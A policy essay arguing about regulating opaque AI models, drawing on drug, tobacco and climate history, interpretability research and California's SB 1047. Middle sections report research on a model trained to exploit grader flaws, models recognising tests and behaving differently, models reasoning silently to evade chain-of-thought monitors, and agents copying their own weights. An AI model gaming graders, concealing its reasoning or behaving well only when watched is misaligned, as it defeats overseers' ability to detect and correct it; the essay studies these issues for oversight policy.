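Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators cannot rely on tests of AI models as they do on tests of cars and drugs, because a test is useful only if a causal theory connects its results to future performance. For cars, Newton's second law, $F = ma$, implies that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. For drugs, researchers know from pharmacology that body weight matters, so they know which patients to enrol in a trial and which later patients the results will apply to. There is no comparable theory of deep-learning models, so nobody knows which test questions represent the questions a model will get in use.

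Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes a set of test requests, and by accident every dangerous one contains the word "help". A model can pass by refusing any request with that word, and later tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asks without using it. They argue that larger tests don't solve this, because developers adjust their models until they pass. They would therefore require a human to approve every decision in high-risk uses, however well the model does on tests, and put warning labels on other uses.

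They concede that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. But they reply that scientists correct their theory when a drug causes unexpected harm, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct.

The 49 FDA drugs are a problem for this argument. Nobody clearly understood how they worked, so their trial results held up in ordinary use mostly because patients were assigned at random, the product stayed the same and patients stayed much alike. General knowledge of biology also helped, since doctors know a good deal about which patients are fragile. The more important difference between drugs and AI models is in who uses them. Unlike patients taking a drug, some AI users look for wordings that defeat a model's safeguards, and testers cannot draw a random sample from requests that people have yet to invent.

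The medical approach can work for a narrow use. Suppose a hospital has a model draft discharge letters, and doctors check a random 3,000 of them and find no dangerous errors. By the rule above, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, and the doctors can work this out without knowing anything about the model's internals. So Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they write that we cannot be certain about deep learning "to any extent". But the result holds only for that hospital and that version of the model, so if the supplier replaces the model, the doctors have to start counting again.

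Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, as a warning of what happens when control before sale fails. American regulators also acted on the drug long before anyone knew how it caused harm. The West German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the market because she found the safety data inadequate. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work and strengthened the safety rules. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy. Researchers did not identify a protein through which it harms embryos until 2010. Regulators had relied instead on evidence about which patients it hurt and at what stage of pregnancy.

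### Tobacco and fossil fuels

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung-cancer patients in London hospitals with other patients and found that the lung-cancer patients were much more likely to be heavy smokers. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar result in the United States that year. Neither team could say how smoke made a cell cancerous. In 1954 American cigarette makers said in newspaper advertisements that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research. Casper and colleagues see this tactic as a warning for AI policy.

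The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress required a warning on packets from 1966, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971, and gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in 2009. Researchers did not show until 1996 that a substance from smoke binds to a cancer-related gene, p53, at the points where lung tumours often have mutations. A legislature that required this evidence of a mechanism before acting would have waited 32 years after the Surgeon General's report. The Surgeon General's office estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. Earlier laws would not have saved all of them, because many people kept smoking after the warnings.

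Scientists understood the basic mechanism by which fossil fuels warm the climate before governments acted on it. John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in 1859, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the gas would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. President Johnson's science advisers warned about the warming in 1965. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees of warming. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 without binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but it took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

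Waiting did little to reduce the uncertainty about that central number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in 2013, and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 degrees in 2021. Scientists did learn in the meantime that the warming had begun and that people were causing it.

Governments acted decades after the warnings in both cases, even though they knew the mechanism of harm in one of them. The cost of acting and the strength of the industries probably caused more of the delay than the state of the science did, so a breakthrough in interpretability might not hurry a legislature much. But doctors could already count lung-cancer patients by 1950, whereas an AI catastrophe that has yet to happen has no victims to count.

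### Alarms that proved false

The European Environment Agency collected delays like these in its *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* reports. Every case study in the first volume (2001) concerned a warning that governments failed to act on. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precaution that proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for them. They searched the literature and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and came away with 88 alleged false alarms. A case counted as a real false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk, and if later science showed, with a confidence of at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews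 by international scientific bodies where these existed, then on national ones, then on journal articles. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late Lessons* (2013), list all the cases:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
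| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The critics' lists of scares included global warming, acid rain and ozone depletion. Hansen and Tickner class all three as real and conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

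The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because there could be as many as 36 false alarms if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless. Safety is also hard to prove. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies carcinogens had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the 2007 study labelled highly uncertain risks "real" on questionable grounds, for instance by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

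The definition also leaves out expensive rules against small but real dangers, even when they cost too much for the good they did. Genetically modified organisms are among the unsettled cases, so the count omits any useful crops that the rules prevented. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research which found that businesses suspend investment when regulators take more than six years to decide, and that the EU's precautionary approach discouraged investment in modified crops. Still, most of the 88 cases came from a few books critical of regulation, whose writers had every reason to include their best examples. Only four cases held up as false alarms, which is fair evidence that provable ones are rare.

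Of the four cases, swine flu led to the most deaths. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one from 1918, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, which was in effect an if-then rule. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people were vaccinated before the government suspended the programme, because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, at a rate of one in 100,000 to 200,000. A trial would have needed some 300,000 people or more to be likely to include even one case. The pandemic never came, and the government paid $83 million in compensation on top of the cost of the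 programme.

The other false alarms did less damage. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to guard against a blight that proved mild. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animal studies found harm, and the FDA did not allow irradiated spices until 1983, two years after the World Health Organization had judged irradiated food safe. Consumers lost little because better hygiene could do much the same job as irradiation. In 1977 Congress required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder tumours in rats.

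Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, but the saccharin warning lasted until 2000. It was removed because researchers had worked out how saccharin caused tumours in rats and found that the process did not appear to matter in humans. Lawmakers had not needed to understand this mechanism to require the warning, but they did need to understand it to remove the warning. Interpretability research might likewise help lift AI rules by showing that an alarming test result comes from something peculiar to the test.

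### What early rules cost innovators

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared the first medical device of each new kind with the similar devices that followed. The first devices entered the market between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). They spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the approval process than the later ones, which implies about 28 months against 21. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be first with a new kind of device, which fits the idea that they find it harder to pay for the wait.

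Stern found that FDA approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell once the agency published objective guidelines. The first companies to apply lost time largely because neither they nor the FDA had settled what an application should contain. For AI, this favours early, specific guidance over no guidance or a vague duty to be safe. But guidelines help only if the agency knows which tests to ask for, and the right tests for frontier models are still in dispute.

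Other work on devices suggests that the best level of strictness changes with experience. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American rules with the looser European ones. They estimated that American testing requirements were close to the best level for society and that Europe would gain from more testing. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied established types of device for which the FDA later relaxed its rules. Innovation rose, most among small firms, with no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also supports strict rules that loosen as a technology proves itself, though for reasons unrelated to devices.

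### What hindsight hides

People choose historical cases after they know how they turned out, and this is as true of tobacco as of the cars and reactors that Collingridge picked. In 1950 smoking was one of several suspected causes of lung cancer, and Doll later recalled that he had first suspected the tar on the roads. A legislature that acted on every plausible suspicion of the time would have passed many laws based on suspicions that are now forgotten and so left out of the comparison.

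Successful precaution is also hard to see, because nobody can identify the people it saved. Thalidomide is a rare exception, because other countries sold the drug and researchers could compare their births with American ones. AI offers fewer such comparisons. When a company releases a chatbot worldwide on the same day, researchers can learn from differences only where a law or the company withholds something.

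AI developers also replace their products faster than drug makers do. The cancer drugs on the accelerated route had been on sale for a median of 2.2 years before the first safety action, and the compound was still the one patients had taken in the trials. Follow-up that slow would often uncover a fault in an AI model only after its developer had retired it.

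## What research on model internals has shown

People who want lawmakers to wait usually expect research to make AI models easier to understand in the meantime. In the worked example of a model's release, waiting for a laboratory was better than a gradual release only if the laboratory caught at least 47 percent of harmful systems. Interpretability researchers have made progress since 2025, but nobody knows whether their methods would catch that share. Meanwhile, some evidence about models that is easy to collect today is becoming harder to get.

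### Reading the numbers

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record all of them but can't directly tell what they mean, partly because each number helps represent many ideas at once.

One approach is to search for features, which are patterns of activation that match something a person can name, such as Texas or flattery. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

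$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is a pattern and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the texts that trigger it.

Circuit tracing follows how features in one layer raise or lower features in later layers, up to the model's answer. Researchers can check a circuit by changing its features and observing the effect on the answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for Texas were active before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

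Probing is a simpler method. Researchers record a model's activations on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a linear function of the activations that separates the two groups. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every reply. But it detects only what resembles its examples, and researchers have few real examples of models deceiving anyone.

### What the methods found and what they missed

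The Dallas circuit was one of the successes. Anthropic's researchers said tracing gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the computation, and tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. They also found that when Claude added 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit along separate paths. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even when nothing is at stake.

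In another experiment in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the software that graded its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, the training data and the model's behaviour. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, failed.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, any true success rate from about 19 to 99 percent would fit the result, so it does not show that the rate is above 47 percent. All four teams also examined the same model, which had a deliberately planted flaw. Almost every reported detection rate depends on planted flaws, because researchers can count hits and misses only when they know how many flaws there are, and nobody knows how many arise on their own in training.

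Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a discouraging result in March 2025 when it tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. Plain probes did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes limited to a few sparse-autoencoder features, which are easier for people to interpret, did worse on the unfamiliar kinds. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to safety problems on which it could measure progress. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models working as agents through long chains of reasoning. The probe result is less discouraging for regulators than for scientists, since a regulator may be content with a reliable detector that nobody can fully explain.

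Developers have also begun to use these methods before release. One weakness of Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. Researchers suppressed the internal features linked to fake or suspicious situations, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change of course, Nanda names this work as an influence.

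A newer tool produces explanations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, $V$, turns an activation into a written description, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the error small, in essence

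$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

A description that lets the second copy rebuild the activation must contain a good deal of information about it. But the training does not reward the text for being true or clear, so the two copies could in principle end up using wording that works between them and misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the lack of an explicit incentive for faithfulness, but found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied.

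Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model was treating its situation as a test without writing so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool outperformed those without it. The audit findings are case studies, so they show that the tool can detect unstated test awareness but not how often it misses it.

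### Amodei's forecast

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the long-run aim of this research as something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He guessed that this might take five to ten years, but feared there was less time than that, since AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

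In the essay, Amodei argued that interpretability was too immature for a law to require its use, because it was unclear what such a law should ask companies to do. He proposed instead that the law require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Firms could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were being careful. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability a year or two to catch up. So a well-informed supporter of interpretability research wanted disclosure rules straight away, and rules about model internals only later, if at all.

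As of December 2026, the goal looks out of reach on its original schedule, though up to a year remains, depending on how one reads "by 2027". It is also hard to judge whether the goal has been met, because nobody knows how many problems there are in total and so what would count as "most model problems". In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist still titled a section of *An Alien Mind* "Intellect we don't fully understand" (Pachocki, 2026). The capability forecast has held up better. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei still thought AI more capable than everyone might be one or two years away, and by November several other forecasters had moved their dates closer to his.

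Anthropic's own team has changed what it is trying to do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of neural networks, built up by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside more basic research. Lindsey gives several reasons:

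- Investigators increasingly need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something it should not have done.
- Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve.
- Alignment training, which is meant to give a model good aims and habits, often carries over poorly to new situations.

Two leading teams, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now put urgent safety work ahead of completely explaining a model. This could be a sign of maturity, since nobody would assign a team to such work if its tools were useless. But a legislature that is waiting for researchers to understand AI models is waiting for something these teams have made a lower priority, and it can more reasonably expect better detectors.

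### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Much of what outsiders know about a model's thinking comes from the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language before they answer, which is easier to study than their internals. A person or another AI model can read this text for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions might affect it.

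Monitoring a model through its written reasoning could stop working if the model becomes able to solve hard problems without writing anything down, or becomes better at controlling what it writes. In March 2026 OpenAI found that its models had little control over their written reasoning, and published the result under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November the company was less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as developers scale them up.

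The study links unwritten reasoning to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were also better at reasoning without written steps, and that some changes to a model's architecture improved this ability too. Later stages of training could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor would catch misconduct. But if the link with perplexity holds, making a model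 better also makes its written reasoning less informative, even if the developer does nothing careless. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks every frontier developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute measured unwritten reasoning with mathematics problems, estimating how long each would take a strong student. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about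 40 minutes without writing any working, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Solving a competition problem silently is harmless, but a monitor that reads only written reasoning would miss a plan that took the same amount of thought.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts in May 2026, found that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether developers will move to designs that reason entirely in internal states. The paper also identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and concluded that newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

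Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest that developers could reverse some of the damage. They and their co-authors added a stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning $C$ is informative about its output $Y$, in the sense of mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The method improved monitoring on all three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less informative, and it also helped with models that had not been degraded. It is not yet known whether it works on frontier models that have little need to write out their reasoning, and a developer would have to choose to use it.

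In the economic models of waiting, a planner who delays loses time and money but never information. But a regulator may be able to learn less from the written reasoning of 2028's models than from that of 2026's. If legislators want developers to record how far each model can reason without writing, the records will be more useful if they start now, while there is still a baseline. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes reporting on five conditions that monitoring needs, with an indicator for each that shows whether it still holds.

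### How long waiting can last

If the brain scan takes five to ten years from the date of Amodei's essay, it will arrive between 2030 and 2035. Forecasters disagree about whether that is early enough.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very capable AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects it later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

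Interpretability has time to mature if Erdil's median forecast is right, but not nearly enough if the AI Futures Project's forecast is. Even on Erdil's view, a legislature that planned to act in 2029 would have a one-in-five chance of being late.

Neither forecast is reliable enough to base a legislative timetable on. Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three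 months. The forecasters are paying attention to evidence, but dates that change this quickly are a poor basis for a waiting period.

Waiting for interpretability to mature before legislating works only if AI speeds up interpretability considerably more than it speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities. AI will plausibly speed up interpretability, and AI agents already carry out some audits. But suppose a "brain scan" for AI models needs eight more years of work at the old pace and dangerous capabilities need four. If AI doubles the speed of both, the brain scan arrives in four years and dangerous capabilities in two, so the capabilities still come first. Parliaments would also have half as long to respond, without any matching speed-up in their procedures.

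### Which legal questions depend on model internals

Legislators don't need a complete explanation for most of what they want to know. Usually they can ask for a test, a record or a comparison:

| Legal question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the model make a serious error in one fixed task? | A random sample of its outputs, checked by people |
| Did it reject an applicant because of her sex? | The same application, run many times with only the sex changed |
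| Can it help a novice make a weapon? | Tests can show that it can, but are weaker at showing that it can't |
| Did the developer take reasonable care? | The developer's records and those of its peers |
| Does the model hide its aims? | Evidence from internals, together with realistic tests |
| Can a strict rule safely be relaxed? | Sometimes the mechanism, as with saccharin |

The question about hidden aims is different because a model that hides its aims and one that has nothing to hide could behave identically whenever anybody is looking. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has such aims, and that a model of this kind would pass any one test with probability $r$. An honest model always passes. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the odds that the model is hiding something shrink to

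$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r^n.$$

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would misbehave in deployment, and let $r$ be the chance that such a model passes any one test. If $r$ is 0.9, fifty clean tests cut the 10 percent to about 0.06 percent. If the model recognises every test and behaves well because of it, $r$ is 1, and even a million clean tests leave the probability at 10 percent. Instead of running more of the same tests, researchers can make tests more realistic or examine the model's internals for signs that it is treating the situation as a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

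A detector of hidden aims would still be poor grounds by itself for refusing a licence. A probe might catch 90 percent of the replies in which a model conceals something and wrongly flag 1 percent of the rest. If one reply in 10,000 conceals something, a million replies would contain 100 such cases. The probe would flag 90 of them along with about 10,000 replies that conceal nothing, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The flags could help investigators decide where to look next, but a flag alone would not show that a model was concealing something. For now, a law could reasonably require developers to report whether and how they checked for test awareness and what they found, but not to prove that a model has no hidden aims.

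Courts will face the same uncertainty about model internals after an accident. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, because legal accountability depends on that ability. Investigators have so far relied mainly on what models write. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that METR's 91-page report on a break-in by OpenAI's agents never uses the word "interpretability". METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either.

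Requiring developers to preserve a model and its logs after a serious incident would help investigators, whatever the state of the science. They could rerun the model to see what changed its behaviour, and could examine it again years later with better interpretability tools. Storage would cost a developer little, although the developer would have to guard a dangerous model against theft.

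## How bills in the United States treated unexplained behaviour

Legislators in the United States have never made an explanation of model internals a condition for acting. They have had to decide, though, how much a developer must know about its own model to obey the law, which depends on how a bill words the developer's duty. California's lawmakers reworded that duty three times between March 2024 and September 2025, and each change let a developer comply while knowing less about what its model might do. New York's legislature followed a similar path. Congress had enacted no comparable statute by early December 2026, though its members had proposed measures ranging from a freeze on state laws to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

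### Excluding the possibility of danger

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, about ten times as many as the largest training runs were thought to have used. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, Wiener relied on computing power because it predicts a model's average performance quite well, though it predicts performance on any single task less well. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it could help to build a weapon, which is partly why the bill used a quantity that a developer can measure in advance and that tends to rise with ability.

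Under the March version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included those that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included the ability to cause damage on that scale by acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human. The developer had to leave a margin for safety, allow for changes that people might make to the model after training, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

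A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. They argued that a developer can test a model only by training it, yet could not start training until it had made the determination. According to the committee's analysis, they had misread the bill, which required a developer only to determine whether it could make the finding. If it could not, it could still train the model under safeguards, including tighter cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The analysis added that most developers would probably be unable to make the determination before training. The drafters therefore treated ignorance about a new model as normal and required precautions for it.

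The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, made the determination an optional "limited duty exemption". But a developer without the exemption had to write a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The protocol also had to name the tests and results that would be enough to rule out the danger.

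Structural engineers can give that kind of assurance about a bridge because they can calculate its strength from the steel and the design. AI developers can't do an equivalent calculation, so they must rely on tests, which are better at revealing a dangerous capability than at ruling one out. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability, and tests miss such capabilities 30 percent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance is still about 3 percent. To reduce it to 0.1 percent, the tests would have to miss fewer than one such capability in 100. Nobody can verify a miss rate that low without trying the tests on many models already confirmed to be dangerous.

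The clause about later changes made the standard harder still. The bill counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out. Suppose people could modify a model in 20 independent ways, each with a 1 percent chance of producing a hazardous capability. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

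A developer could be 99 percent sure about each modification on the list and still be far from ruling out the possibility. If it understood the model's internals well, it might instead check once whether the model had the underlying knowledge.

The April text offered one route to the exemption that required no knowledge of a model's internals. A developer could claim it if its model did worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than a model that already had the exemption. This route was useless to whoever was training the most capable model. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. Collingridge would have approved of making errors easy to admit, but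 many dangerous abilities could come to light well after 30 days.

### From assurance to care

In August 2024 Wiener weakened the duty on developers by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, that Wiener made the change because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every harm.

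Reasonable care is the usual standard in American negligence law, and it concerns what a person did, given what they could have known. Judge Learned Hand gave it a well-known formula in 1947. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the loss $L$:

$$B < P L.$$

Suppose a test would reduce the chance of a $500 million disaster by 0.1 percentage points. By Hand's reasoning, the test is worth up to $500,000, so a developer that skipped it to save $200,000 was careless. Nobody can calculate the reduction in risk exactly for an opaque model, but a jury only has to find that it was above 0.04 percentage points. A developer that promises assurance, by contrast, has to show that the remaining danger is small.

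The text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. Casper and colleagues later recommended a similar comparison of company documents. The text also required the developer to send the attorney general a signed statement that included an assessment of the risk that its own protocol might be insufficient.

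Calvin describes another amendment prompted by the state of the science. The bill had required developers to set out specific tests before training began. Because testing often proceeds by trial and error, the amendment required them to record the tests before release instead.

Even after the change to reasonable care, the final bill required some knowledge of the model. It barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Even a developer that followed the best protocol in the industry would have to judge, from imperfect tests, whether its model was too dangerous to release.

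The final bill dealt with unexplained behaviour most directly in its definition of a safety incident. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The April text had required a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", so the final wording covered single episodes too. An engineer can apply this definition by comparing what the user asked for with what the model did, without knowing why the model did it. The developer had to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. Investigations of model behaviour can take months, so a deadline that started only once the developer had an explanation would have produced few reports.

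The phrase about users' requests is very broad when applied to AI agents, which take many steps that nobody explicitly asked for. It covers both an agent that deletes an old file to free disk space and one that copies its own weights to an outside server, so the condition about critical harm has to separate the two. In less obvious cases, the developer would have had to judge how much the odd behaviour mattered, which depends on knowing why the model did it more than the definition suggests.

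### The opponents' letters and the veto

Some of the most specific objections about scientific uncertainty came from California Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She argued that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm, and that the bill relied on official guidance that did not yet exist. Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren, then wrote to Governor Newsom. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024) reported their view that methods for understanding and regulating AI were in their infancy.

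The final bill partly addressed the point about guidance. The April version required developers to implement all the guidance that applied to them, while the version from the end of August only required them to consider it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still objected. They wrote to the speaker of the state assembly on 19 August that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that they saw no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law. But they supported protection for whistleblowers and praised the new requirement that developers publish their protocols. Their argument from immature science therefore applied to the bill's substantive rules but not to its disclosure rules.

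Lofgren and Eshoo thought the country should guard against AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical tools that people need to make them. This defence is sensible and works however opaque the model is, but only against weapons that need special materials. It would not stop a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

Wiener responded to the complaint about missing standards by saying that a legislature that waited for them to become completely clear would never legislate. In a letter, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its co-signatories argued that SB 1047 regulated the development of models when it should have regulated their misuse. Someone who holds that view would oppose the bill even if researchers could explain every weight. However, when a model does harm that no user asked for, there may be no misuser to prosecute.

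Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. The veto message gives three main objections:

- The bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It could therefore give the public a false sense of security.
- It ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and so applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.
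- It was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

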